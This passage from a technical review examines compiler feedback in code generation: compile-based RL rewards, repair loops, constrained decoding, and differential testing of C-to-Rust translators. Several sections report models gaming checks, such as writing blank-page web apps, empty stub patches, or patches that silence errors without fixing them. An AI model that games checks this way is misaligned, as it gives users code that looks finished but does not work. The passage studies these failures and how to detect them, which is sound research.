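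Even those 9.5 points are weak evidence about the value of half credit for compiling. The branches with and without it finished 0.5 points apart, or two tasks out of 400. Both rewarded correct repairs, which the compile-only run did not. Half credit may have helped in other ways, since the branch without it took more steps and ended abnormally more often. It may also matter most at the start of training, when correct repairs are rare. The branches cannot test that, because all three started from a model already trained on the layered reward.

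Research on partial credit for tests supports the same conclusion. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward for the share of tests passed with a reward for passing all of them. Rewarding the share gives a training signal on hard problems where no attempt passes every test, but it did not reliably produce better models. A program that passes more tests is often no closer to passing all of them, and partly correct programs in the same group can produce opposing updates to the model. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on execution whenever an oracle is available, and using other signals only to supplement sparse execution results.

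The reliability of the build-repair results depends on how accurate the judge is. Li and colleagues had people review 400 patches that the judge had already assessed, 100 from each of four training runs, without telling them the judge's verdict or which run each patch came from. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 360 patches. Of the other 40, the judge had approved 24 that the reviewers rejected, and 11 of those 24 silenced the error message without fixing its cause. Agreement was 89% for the compile-only run and 90% or 91% for the others, so the judge doesn't seem to have been biased towards any run.

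That is reassuring about the comparison between rewards, but the reviewers also compared each patch with the developer's repair, so a patch that looks equivalent but behaves differently could pass both. The experiment also covers only one model and one family of build environments. It is good evidence that a compile-only reward can fail to improve repairs, but weaker evidence that it makes them worse, since the reported decline was slight.

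### Web apps that compile to a blank page

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, report an easily visible failure. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to respond to short requests by writing web apps in React, a JavaScript library for building interfaces. An app counted as compiling if a build tool could convert it into a web page and a browser could render the page without errors.

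One version of the reward used only the compiler and a linter, a program that flags suspicious or untidy code. The compile rate on 203 test requests rose to about 74%, but the model had learned to produce apps that rendered as blank pages. For example, when asked for a crop rotation planner, it wrote a heading, two labelled input boxes and then a string of meaningless, repetitive words. Two attributes lacked a closing quotation mark. React's markup language allows a quoted attribute to run over several lines, which may be why the compiler raised no error. The quality of the apps, as judged by another model from screenshots, did not improve during training.

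Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it was a failure to improve and probably not a semantic regression. In a run with standard GRPO, the compile rate was still near zero after dozens of training steps, so the starting model must have produced few working apps that training could break.

Quality began to improve once Yang and colleagues added a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the source code and scored whether it did what the user had asked. Compilation improved too. With the full set of rewards, which also included a score for the screenshot, the best training methods reached compile rates of 88% to 94%. As in the build repairs, rewarding compilation alone was not the best way to get code that compiles. They trained most configurations only once, so the exact percentages may not be reliable, but the blank page is unlikely to be due to chance.

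### Five rewards compared on the same tests

Neither of those experiments checked programs against tests. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did so for five rewards, using two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. These models refine a whole program over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. The training used a variant of GRPO with ten attempts per task, and only Python problems.

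The simplest reward, for format, required only that the output contain some code. The syntax reward required that Python be able to parse it. A third used the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for faults such as undefined names and unreachable code without running the program. A fourth measured similarity to a reference solution, and the last was the share of unit tests passed. For the evaluation, each model made three attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved only if all three passed every test. These are the percentages solved on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of problems:

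| Reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | DiffuCoder: LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | Dream-Coder: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |

DiffuCoder solved half as many LiveCodeBench problems when trained with the syntax reward as with the test reward. Ouyang and colleagues take this as a sign that rewarding well-formed code encourages programs that parse but are wrong. However, Dream-Coder did twice as well with the syntax reward as with the test reward.

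The comparison has no results for the untrained models, so it does not directly show whether any reward raised or lowered correctness. Results with the format reward are a rough substitute, because that reward teaches a model very little about programming. With the syntax reward, DiffuCoder scored 13 points lower on HumanEval and 7 points lower on LiveCodeBench than with the format reward, while Dream-Coder scored less than a point lower on each. But DiffuCoder also scored 11 points lower on HumanEval with the test reward than with the format reward, which is odd because the test reward measures correctness. With one training run per reward, some of these gaps may be noise.

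Ouyang and colleagues also combined the rewards and plotted each part during training. The format and syntax rewards rose quickly and levelled off, and they accounted for most of the rise in the total reward. The share of tests passed stayed low and erratic. Once all ten attempts at a task parse, the syntax reward adds the same amount to each, so it no longer affects their ranking or guides the model.

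Adding format and syntax rewards to the test reward lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench result from 14.9% to 10.7% but raised Dream-Coder's from 3.6% to 9.3%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that easy rewards interfere when the tests already give a useful signal, but help when a model passes too few tests to learn much from them. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two models.

Pylint gives the most encouraging evidence for training without tests. It gave DiffuCoder the best results of any single reward on both benchmarks, 13 points ahead of the test reward on HumanEval, and made each training attempt about 9% faster because no code had to be run. For Dream-Coder, its lead over the test reward was much smaller, at 1.8 points on HumanEval and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench. Like a compiler, Pylint checks code without reference to the task, but it catches many more of the faults that tend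 to accompany wrong programs, and its graded score can separate attempts that all parse.

### Training that also raised test results

Training that includes a compile reward sometimes produces more programs that pass their tests. Each case below combined the compile reward with a second signal about the task.

On tasks with unit tests, PPOCoder's reward was −1 for a compile error, −0.6 for a crash, −0.3 for a failed test and 1 for passing every test. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, the share of programs from the 770-million-parameter CodeT5 that passed every test rose from 1.30% to 1.74%. With five attempts per problem, the share of problems solved rose from 1.72% to 3.56%. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) used a similar graded reward, with partial credit for valid syntax, for running and for matching some of the expected output. In a small pilot, the model trained this way wrote valid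 code more often and was the only one in the comparison to pass any tests. Both rewards included test results, so neither experiment shows the effect of rewarding compilation alone.

*Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to using compilation alone as the reward, because it uses no tests in training. If a Java program fails to compile, the method cuts it off at the first error and gives a reward of −1 there, which marks roughly where the model went wrong. If the program compiles, a discriminator compares it with a reference solution, and the program scores well if the discriminator cannot identify which of the two the model wrote. A stub compiles but looks nothing like a real solution, so it should score badly.

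They then ran the trained models on MBJP, a set of basic Java problems with tests:

| Model | Compile | Pass tests | Conditional correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 60.7% → 71.8% | 4.54% → 5.08% | 7.5% → 7.1% |
| CodeT5, 770 million | 56.4% → 62.7% | 4.17% → 6.32% | 7.4% → 10.1% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 44.4% → 53.1% | 1.88% → 2.03% | 4.2% → 3.8% |

All three models wrote more correct programs after training, and the number from CodeT5 rose by half. With 100 attempts per problem, the share of problems that CodeT5 solved at least once rose from 9.3% to 16.5%. Jain and colleagues also report better results than they got from supervised training or from an earlier reward-training method that used compiler feedback.

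They argue that both parts of the reward are necessary, and give an example in which the task was to print "bust" if three numbers add up to 22 or more, and "win" otherwise. A model trained with the discriminator alone wrote code close to the reference solution but with trivial errors, while a model trained with the compiler alone wrote code that passed every static check but made no sense. The second failure is the same kind as the blank web pages, though one example doesn't establish how common it was.

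After training, programs from CodeT5 that compiled were more likely to be correct than before, but those from CodeGen and GPT-2 were slightly less likely to be, because the number of compiling programs grew faster than the number of correct ones.

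## Experiments that use compiler feedback while code is generated

Compiler feedback can also change a generator's output without changing the model. A program around the model returns error messages to it, restarts it, or stops it from writing certain tokens. Since this involves no training, no reward encourages the model to write stubs. But there are usually several ways to get rid of an error message, including deleting the code.

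### A repair loop that accepted empty patches

Nepal and colleagues saw this in their work on security flaws. They took 203 vulnerable functions from Big-Vul, a collection of real flaws in C and C++ projects with the developers' fixes. In their main comparison, three models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, each wrote 15 patches per function. They also ran their three-round repair loop on two versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, one of which had extra training in following instructions.

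The compile rate of the instruction-tuned version rose from 3.9% to 9.4%, or from 8 functions to 19. Searching the loop's outputs by hand, Nepal and colleagues found 14 patches that compiled but repaired nothing. For one of them, the task was to fix a function that could read past the end of a buffer. The model returned this:

```c
typedef struct NTLM_MESSAGE_HEADER
{
 // your fields here
} NTLM_MESSAGE_HEADER;
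```

An empty data structure has replaced the function. The instruction-tuned version produced 12 of the 14 patches. Nepal and colleagues don't report the round in which each one appeared, but 12 would be enough to account for the whole gain of 11 functions. They may have missed other such patches, because they used keywords and length to select candidates before reading them.

The compiler probably rejected some correct patches here, so the loop could have lost them even though it leaves compiling code alone. A function taken out of its project refers to types and helper functions that the compiler cannot find. Nepal and colleagues wrote a harness that adds made-up declarations for the missing names, but many functions still failed to compile. In the main comparison, they traced about 64% of compile failures to the experimental setup. Missing project context caused 44%, and another 15% to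 19% occurred because Big-Vul had stripped the return type from the stored function. Malformed C from the models caused less than a fifth.

A patch that would have worked inside its project could fail the check, and the loop would then prompt the model to rewrite it. Many error messages must also have concerned problems that the model could neither see nor fix. Deleting the function is one of the few ways to pass the check in that situation, which may be why it was so common.

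### What the compile rate measured

The missing return types also explain why the same patches compiled much more often under the 1989 C standard, which allows functions to omit them. For the largest model, the share that compiled rose from 3.3% to 8.9%, about as large a gain as three rounds of feedback produced.

By contrast, a change that improved the patches had little effect on the compile rate. Nepal and colleagues raised the length limit from 256 to 512 tokens on 70 of the functions. The share of patches that were cut off fell from 33–48% to 16–18%, and the patches became more similar to the developers' fixes. The compile rate rose by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

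Ranking the three models by compile rate also gave the opposite order to ranking them by CodeBLEU, which scores similarity to the human fixes. The smallest model's fixes compiled most often, at 5.5%, but resembled the human fixes least. The confidence intervals for the compile rates overlap, so the true order could be different.

Similarity to the human fix also fails as an alternative measure, because code that repairs nothing can score highly. Nepal and colleagues submitted each vulnerable function unchanged as its own repair. These copies scored 0.775 on CodeBLEU, while the three models averaged between 0.46 and 0.68. A typical fix alters only a few lines, so a copy matches nearly everything except the lines that needed to change. A *no-op baseline* of this kind takes minutes to compute, and if it beats every model, the score is not measuring repair.

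### Scoring only the edit

Nepal and colleagues therefore examined a score called diff_F1, which compares the edits and ignores the unchanged lines. It breaks the lines that the developer removed and the lines that the model removed into tokens, and measures their overlap as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's removed tokens that the developer also removed, and recall is the share of the developer's removed tokens that the model removed. The score averages the results for removed and added lines, which are calculated the same way. If the developer only added or only removed lines, the score uses only the result for that type of change.

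An unchanged copy removes and adds nothing, so it scores 0, whereas CodeBLEU had rewarded such copies. Scoring patches this way revealed that the two DeepSeek models had returned the input unchanged in about a quarter of their patches, compared with 7% for the smallest model.

Stubs are harder to catch. In an invented example, a function body has 40 tokens and the developer replaced 10 of them. A stub that deletes all 40 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%, so its F1 for removals is 0.4. If the line it adds shares no tokens with the developer's, diff_F1 is 0.2. When Nepal and colleagues replaced the body of every test function with one that only returned 0, the average was 0.22, slightly above the 0.21 for their largest model's real attempts. Wrapping a whole function in an instruction to skip it, which removes no lines, averaged only 0.03. The 14 patches from the loop scored between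 0.08 and 0.48.

A diff_F1 score of 0 is a reliable sign that a patch did nothing useful by the developer's standard, but a middling score means little. Nepal and colleagues recommend the metric only as a screen before tests. They had no tests and never ran a patch, so it is unknown how many of the compiling patches removed the flaw. Similarity to the human fix fell as the loop went on, but with only 8 to 19 compiling patches from the instruction-tuned version, the drop could be due to chance. The 14 patches show that a repair loop can reward deletion, but not how often a stronger model would delete code if it were given the whole project.

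### Loops that also produced more correct programs

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, gave the compiler complete programs instead of isolated functions. They tested 16 models of 135 million to 70 billion parameters on 699 programming tasks in C, with up to five attempts per task. The compile rate rose for every model, by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. For most models, similarity to a reference solution barely changed. Kjellberg and colleagues conclude from this that feedback repaired the errors without altering what the programs do, but similarity scores are too coarse to support that conclusion.

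Kjellberg and colleagues' manual check of three tasks is more informative, though small. With compiler feedback, the number of correct programs across the 16 models rose from 12 to 16 out of 48, and the number of partly correct ones rose from 10 to 18, while incorrect ones fell from 26 to 14. Most of the improvement therefore came from incorrect programs becoming partly correct. Three programs were correct without the compiler but only partly correct with it. These losses may be random, because the programs with and without feedback were generated separately.

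Results are similar for decompilation, which reconstructs source code from machine code. In *HELIOS* (2026), compiler feedback raised the compile rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 85.2% to 94.9%, and the share of correct programs from 49.2% to 53.2%. Before feedback, 58% of the programs that compiled were correct, but the increase in correct programs was about 40% of the increase in compiling ones.

The strongest evidence that feedback helps comes from *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), which compared three procedures for generating Rust code. It tested seven models, from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex to a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. In the first procedure, the model received no feedback. In the second, it received the compiler's messages after each complete output. The third added feedback while the model was still writing.

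A component called a *sealor* turns unfinished code into a complete program so that the compiler can check it. It closes open brackets and fills each gap with a placeholder that fits whatever type the context requires. If the compiler still finds an error, the error is almost certainly in the code already written. The system then stops the model, shows it the unfinished program and the error message, and restarts generation. The sealor's rules ignore errors that later code could fix, such as a call to a function the model has not yet defined. For a small Rust-like language, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved that the method never rejects unfinished code that has a valid completion. For full Rust, they argue this rule by rule, without a machine-checked proof.

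They used two tasks. One was to translate C libraries into Rust file by file, using the 20 hardest of 100 libraries in a benchmark called CRUST-Bench. Leading models could already solve most of the other 80 without feedback. The other was to write 30 small command-line programs with Rust libraries whose interfaces had changed in the previous six months, so that the models' knowledge was likely to be out of date. Each model attempted every task twice. Averaging the results over the seven models and two tasks gives:

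| Compiler feedback | Compile | Correct | Conditional correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 26.4% | 77% |
| After each complete output | 79.3% | 59.5% | 75% |
| During writing as well | 86.9% | 63.0% | 73% |

The average share of outputs with compile errors fell from 65.9% to 20.7% and then 13.1%. Feedback after generation more than doubled the number of correct programs. Some of the improvement may come from extra attempts, since the model without feedback had one try and the others had up to 15 or 20. A fairer baseline would have let the model retry without seeing the compiler's messages.

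Feedback during writing gave the best correctness in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and task, but the gains were uneven. GLM 5.2 rose from 53.3% to 71.7% on the updated libraries, and Kimi K2.7 from 39.9% to 53.9% on translation. These two combinations account for two thirds of the average gain, and the other twelve improved by 1.3 percentage points on average. The largest of the three exceptions was the small Qwen model on the updated libraries, where correctness fell from 48.3% to 41.7% with no change in the compile rate. This drop is four attempts out of 60 and was not statistically significant in the paper's test.

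Early feedback probably helps because the error reports are shorter and more relevant. The typical report came 3 lines after the mistake, compared with 89 lines when the compiler ran only after the whole file was written. Early reports contained 5.5 errors on average instead of 13.8, since one early mistake often causes many later ones.

Conditional correctness fell slightly at each step, which may only reflect the inclusion of harder tasks in the average. But programs that compiled and were wrong rose from 8% to 24% of all outputs. The true number of wrong programs may be higher, because the updated libraries had just over three tests per program.

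### Blocking errors token by token

Constrained decoding is a stricter method. Before the model writes each token, a checker rules out every token that could not lead to a valid program, and the model chooses from the rest without receiving any messages. Any program the model finishes therefore satisfies the checker.

Constrained decoding changes how likely the model is to write each valid program. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five-digit binary strings. A string that starts with 1 can continue in any way, but a string that starts with 0 has to be 00000. Suppose that a model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step. Discarding invalid strings after generation would leave 17 equally likely valid strings, so 00000 would have a probability of 1/17. Constrained decoding allows either digit at the start but forces every string that starts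 with 0 to become 00000, which raises the probability of that string to 1/2.

The distortion occurs because the checker tests only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model was to write one. An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then finish validly. In the example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The equal odds of 0 and 1 therefore become 1 to 16, which restores the probability of 1/17 for a 0.

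For a real model this chance is too hard to compute, because it depends on every possible continuation. Özgü and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate it. On average, this cut the KL divergence from the correct distribution by 75–80% and added at most 25% to the running time. *TreeCoder* (2025) reviews sampling methods that converge on the exact distribution. Özgü and colleagues tested one such method, which took up to 20 times as long as plain constrained decoding. Even an exact correction would only reproduce the result of discarding invalid programs, so it could not raise conditional correctness on a task.

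Two experiments with the same TypeScript tool show that whether the distortion reduces the number of correct programs in practice depends on how people use the checker. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents the tool, which checks types as well as syntax, and tests it on short programming problems with six models of up to 34 billion parameters. The tool more than halved the number of compile errors. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% (about two percentage points) for new code, 5% for translation and 37% for repairing code that did not compile.

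The tool covers only part of TypeScript. To estimate what a complete version would achieve, Mündler and colleagues first let the model generate programs without the constraint and kept those that compiled. They applied the constraint only when regenerating programs that had failed to compile, so it could not replace a correct program with an incorrect one.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same tool to every program. Correctness was lower with the tool in all 24 combinations of model, problem set and sampling randomness, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. In nine of the 24, the compile rate rose while correctness fell, so measuring only the compile rate would have suggested an improvement. For CodeLlama-34B at the least random setting, the share of programs that compiled rose from 92.6% to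 94.9%, while the share that were correct fell from 50.3% to 46.5%.

The main cause was valid code that the tool does not support. Of 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model wrote without constraints, the tool would have rejected 982, or 23%. One of them called `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows and the tool does not. With the constraint on, the model had already written `is` and could continue only with the name of an existing function, so it wrote `isNaN`, a built-in check for values that are not numbers. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens. CodeLlama did this in 4.4% of attempts, which is enough to explain its whole loss.

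Biagiola and colleagues then varied the checker while keeping the task fixed. They used TOML, a configuration file format simple enough for a complete syntax checker. With that checker, a model with 2 billion parameters produced exactly the right file 48.1% of the time, up from 31.3% without constraints. A model with 80 billion parameters scored 62.5% with or without the checker. They next forbade the optional space before an equals sign, which has no effect on a file's meaning. The small model's score fell to 28.6% and the large model's to 1.9%, mostly because the large model ran out of time. Forbidding comments made no difference to either model's score. The drop in accuracy depends on how often the model would have used the forbidden form.

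They also trained the small model with the TypeScript checker as its only reward. Without constraints, its compile rate on one problem set rose from 91.8% to 97.9%, while correctness fell from 35.7% to 32.8%.

### Why correctness rose in some settings

The two TypeScript experiments isolate one condition fairly well, namely whether a procedure changes programs that already work. If it leaves them alone, it can only increase the number of working programs, but if it acts on every program, it can break some. In a repair loop, this protection depends on the accuracy of the compile check. Generative Compilation used the real Rust compiler and supplied the surrounding code. Nepal and colleagues' harness had to guess what was missing, so it could send a good patch back for rewriting.

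The content of the error messages also matters. When a library's interface has changed, the compiler may report that a function now takes three arguments instead of two, which gives the model information about the task that it lacked. Wrong argument counts made up 18% of the errors that interrupted the model on the updated libraries. However, a message about a type defined in a missing file gives the model no information it can use.

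Feedback also helps more when the compile error is a program's only fault. Mündler and colleagues applied their constraint to failed programs from the two strongest models. Of the 47 programs that compiled only on the new attempt, 32 were also correct. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave four models compiler messages and test results. The models fixed syntax errors and crashes much more easily than errors of logic. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark covering several languages, feedback raised the share of programs that passed by five percentage points on average, mainly by reducing compile errors.

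Surrounding code can block crude shortcuts such as deleting a function. In the vulnerability study, nothing else called the function under repair, so the model could delete it without causing a new error. The Rust tasks set the functions' names and types in advance, and each translated file had to fit into a library with the other files in place. Deleting a function that another file uses would stop the library from compiling, although a stub with the right name and types would still compile.

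Model strength is the hardest factor to separate from the rest, because the study with the worst patches also used some of the weakest models. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the Rust translations rose from 8.3% without feedback to 30.3% when it received the compiler's messages after each complete file.

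## Differential testing and an audit of eleven released translators

Most of the experiments so far judged correctness by a fixed set of tests, similarity to a reference solution or a second model's assessment. A translated program allows a better check, because anyone can run the original on a new input to see what the translation should do. *Differential testing* means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their behaviour.

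*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) introduced the method for testing C compilers at the computer company Digital. A computer can generate millions of random test programs, but nobody can work out by hand what each should print. McKeeman therefore ran each program through several compilers and looked for one whose result differed from the rest. He also suggested using the method when replacing old software, if customers depend on the new version behaving as the old one did. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) reports that Google engineers similarly run two versions of the same code on the same input to find regressions.

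### The method step by step

Hassnain's audit of C-to-Rust translators, which turned up the faulty hexagonal-number function, is a good example of how the method works in practice.

The tester first chooses an oracle, the reference for correct behaviour. McKeeman had none, since any of the compilers could be wrong, and most of the bugs he found were in the compilers he was comparing against. In translation, the original program counts as correct even where it has a bug, because the task is to preserve its behaviour. In one library that Hassnain tested, the Rust translation was correct where the original C was wrong, and the difference still counted as a defect.

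Next, the tester builds both programs for the same kind of machine. Build settings can change the result. By default, a Rust debug build panics, or stops with an error, when an integer overflows, while a release build continues with a wrong number. Hassnain used the settings from each translator's pipeline, then retested 88 crashes and wrong integer results under the other settings. All but two still differed from the C program.

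The tester then generates inputs. Bugs often occur at boundaries, so Hassnain's scripts set integer arguments to the ends of their range, powers of two and their neighbours, and some values in between. The scripts ran command-line programs with single flags and pairs of flags, on files that were empty, binary, large or missing. They tested libraries with fixed sequences of calls.

For each input, the harness compares everything an outside observer could see. For a function, this is mainly the return value. For a program, it includes printed output, exit code, error messages and any files the program writes. Comparing only some of these is a common way to miss errors.

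Some differences are not translation errors. The C standard places no requirements on a program that does certain things, such as overflowing a signed integer or reading past the end of an array. This is called *undefined behaviour*, and the program may crash, return anything or appear to work, so differences from the Rust on such inputs are irrelevant. For example, the C function for hexagonal numbers overflows whenever *n* is above 32,768.

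When McKeeman found a difference, he reran the test with a checking function in place of each arithmetic operation, and discarded the test if a check failed. Hassnain counted a difference only if the C code met three conditions on that input. It had to run cleanly under sanitizers, which detect memory errors and undefined operations while a program runs. Its results had to stay the same at three levels of compiler optimisation, because undefined behaviour often makes results vary between levels. Those results also could not depend on whether the compiler treats C's `char` type as signed. These conditions catch most but not all undefined behaviour, and Hassnain excluded two more cases by hand.

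A single bug can produce thousands of differing outputs, so the number of differences is a poor measure of the number of bugs. McKeeman's system automatically shrank each failing test, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, so a person could find the cause. Hassnain traced differences to the Rust code responsible and counted each cause once, as a *defect*. An AI assistant first grouped the differences, and an author who had not seen its labels then reviewed 12 cases. The two agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but disagreed about whether to count two of the cases.

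Finding no differences may only mean that the harness is weak. *Mutation analysis* measures a harness's power by the share of planted bugs it catches. For each bug, the tester takes a translation that agrees with the original, makes one small change, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or adding 1 to a constant, and runs the harness again. Even an excellent harness may not reach 100%, because some changes don't affect what the program does.

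### Fuzzers, symbolic execution and agents

The hardest part is finding an input on which the two programs differ. A *fuzzer* tries huge numbers of generated inputs. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, built one into a C-to-Rust translator and tested it on small C files, mostly from car software. Their tool writes a harness that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into arguments, calls the C and Rust functions, and compares the outputs. It ignores crashes that also occur in the C function. If the fuzzer finds a difference, the tool returns it to the model for another attempt. If the fuzzer finds none before time runs out, the translation counts as a success. Weiss and colleagues regard this as a strong indication that small functions are equivalent, but not as proof.

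Fuzzers are weakest at finding errors that occur only under rare conditions. If a translation is wrong for a single value of a 32-bit integer, a million uniformly random inputs have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that value. Many fuzzers improve these odds by keeping inputs that reach new parts of the code, but this helps only if the faulty case runs code that other cases don't.

*Symbolic execution* covers many inputs at once. It runs a function on symbols instead of numbers and records each output as a formula, with the conditions under which that formula applies. For a function that adds 40 to certain character codes, the output is *cp* + 40 for every such code *cp*. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) used this technique to compare C functions with Rust translations from four models. It derives a formula for each output from both versions and counts the edits needed to turn one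 formula into the other. The outputs match if no edits are needed.

One of the bugs was in a function that decodes UTF-8, a standard way of storing text as bytes. When the second byte of a character is invalid, the C function reports an error and returns the first byte. The Rust version also reports the error but returns a half-decoded value, because the model left out one assignment. The library's own tests checked for the error but not the returned value.

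Bai and Palit reviewed the results for two libraries by hand and found that 86% and 88% of the reported mismatches were real errors. They found no errors that the system had missed. The system was slow, taking 1.5 to 15 hours on eight processor cores for each codebase of 287 to 3,039 lines. It also did not explore every path, and its runs covered 72% to 96% of the Rust instructions.

Hassnain later found an error in one of these libraries that RustAssure cannot detect. The library reads comma-separated values and passes each field to a function that the user supplies. With one option on, the C version distinguishes an empty field from an empty pair of quotation marks, but the Rust translation does not. RustAssure replaces calls to such functions with placeholders, so it does not check what the library passes to them.

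Bai and Palit also tried a fuzzer on 20 buggy functions that their system had found, and it detected only one of the bugs. The other 19 functions never ran to completion, 14 of them because the fuzzer did not support their argument types. The result is therefore weak evidence that symbolic execution searches better, but it does show how hard it is to build a harness that works across two languages.

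In the same experiment, models ranked differently by compile rate and by matching outputs. GPT-4o's functions compiled most often, at 89.8%, and 72% of their outputs matched the C code's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's functions compiled only 48.3% of the time, but 80% of their outputs matched. The difference in matching outputs may come only from the harder functions that GPT-4o alone got to compile.

An AI agent can also look for differences in behaviour. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ACToR, a system in which two agents take turns. One translates the program from C to safe Rust, and the other reads both versions, writes a fuzzer suited to that program, and submits tests on which the outputs differ. The first agent then has to fix the translation without failing any earlier test. The standard setting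 was ten rounds with three new tests in each.

On six programs with hand-written tests that neither agent saw, ACToR's pass rate rose from 89.2% for the first translation to 98.2% after ten rounds. A single attempt by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 94.7%. This comparison requires hidden tests because ACToR had already revised its translations in response to the other tests.

They also translated 57 command-line utilities with ACToR and with a variant whose second agent only tried to write tests that ran more lines of the C code. They then ran each method's translations on the other method's tests. ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the variant's tests, and the variant's passed 58.4% of ACToR's. The gap exaggerates the difference in quality, because ACToR keeps only tests that exposed an error in one of its own translations, and these are likely to be harder. Even so, tests that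 ran most of the C code missed many errors. A test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault, as happens with the hexagonal-number function at *n* = 1.

ACToR took about two and a half hours and $29 per utility, roughly twice the cost of the variant. The experiments covered only single-threaded command-line programs that behave the same way every time.

### When no original exists

A program that a model writes from a plain-language description has no original to compare it with. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways to test software without one. One of these is *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether outputs relate to each other as they should, even when the correct outputs are unknown. For example, shuffling a list should not change the result of sorting it.

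Another option is to have the model write several programs for the same task and compare them with each other. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define *incoherence* as the probability that two such programs give different outputs on a random input. Suppose a program from this model gives the wrong output with probability *E*. Two programs can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, and the probability of that is at most *E* + *E*. So

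incoherence ≤ 2*E*

If the model's programs for a task disagree with each other 10% of the time, they must be wrong at least 5% of the time.

Valentin and colleagues tested this with 16 models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They compared ten programs per task on 1,000 inputs. Disagreement between the programs revealed an error in about two thirds of the tasks that had one. If a task allows only one correct output for each input, a disagreement means that at least one program is wrong. A vague task description may allow more than one correct output.

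The method misses errors that all the programs share. On MBPP tasks where the ten programs' outputs never differed, the programs were still wrong on 19% of inputs on average, compared with 30% across all tasks. The detection rate also depended on how varied the programs were. For GPT-4o on MBPP, it rose from 54% at a low randomness setting to 81% at a high one. This is a serious weakness for detecting damage from compile rewards, because if training led a generator to write the same stub every time, the outputs would always match and the method would find no errors.

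### Eleven translators re-tested

Hassnain found 34 C-to-Rust translators that use a language model and report a success rate from an automatic check. In 25 of them, the repair loop runs the translation on test inputs, but only six of those 25 report results on inputs held out from the loop. Heimdall is the only one of the 34 whose check had been tested on translations known to be wrong.

Hassnain could run the original C and the translated Rust released for eleven translators, and found defective translations from all eleven. There were 160 defects in 126 translations, where a translation is a single function, a library or a whole program. Of these defects, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Another 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs for which the C still has a defined result. In 12 more, the Rust followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of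 the C.

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations:

| System | Translations tested | Defective | Defective but accepted | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 functions | 48 | 48 | at least 78% (integer functions), 60% (others) |
| FLOURINE | 286 functions | 6 | 0 | 88% (integer functions) |
| RustAssure | 2 functions, 2 libraries | 1 | no record | – |
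| C2SaferRust | 4 utilities | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| Syzygy | 1 program | 1 | no record | – |
| RustMap | 94 programs | 14 | 1 (no record for 13) | – |
| His2Trans | 8 libraries | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| SACTOR | 34 translations | 5 | 5 | at most 63% |
| PtrTrans | 1 library | 1 | no record | 91% |
| ACTOR | 149 programs and libraries | 36 | 26 | at least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 programs | 9 | 1 | at least 75% |

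ACTOR in this table is a different system from ACToR, despite the name.

For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. VERT accounts for 48 of the 81, so the total depends heavily on one system. But the same is true of 33 of the 38 from the other six systems that accepted defective translations.

Some checks left out the inputs that would have exposed an error. His2Trans translated a library function that appends the first *n* characters of a string, but the Rust version ignores *n* and appends the whole string. The system replaced the project's tests with 14 of its own, none of which call this function. The project's own test for the function fails on the released Rust. AdaTrans accepted a program that crashes at *n* = 1, a value its fuzzer never tried.

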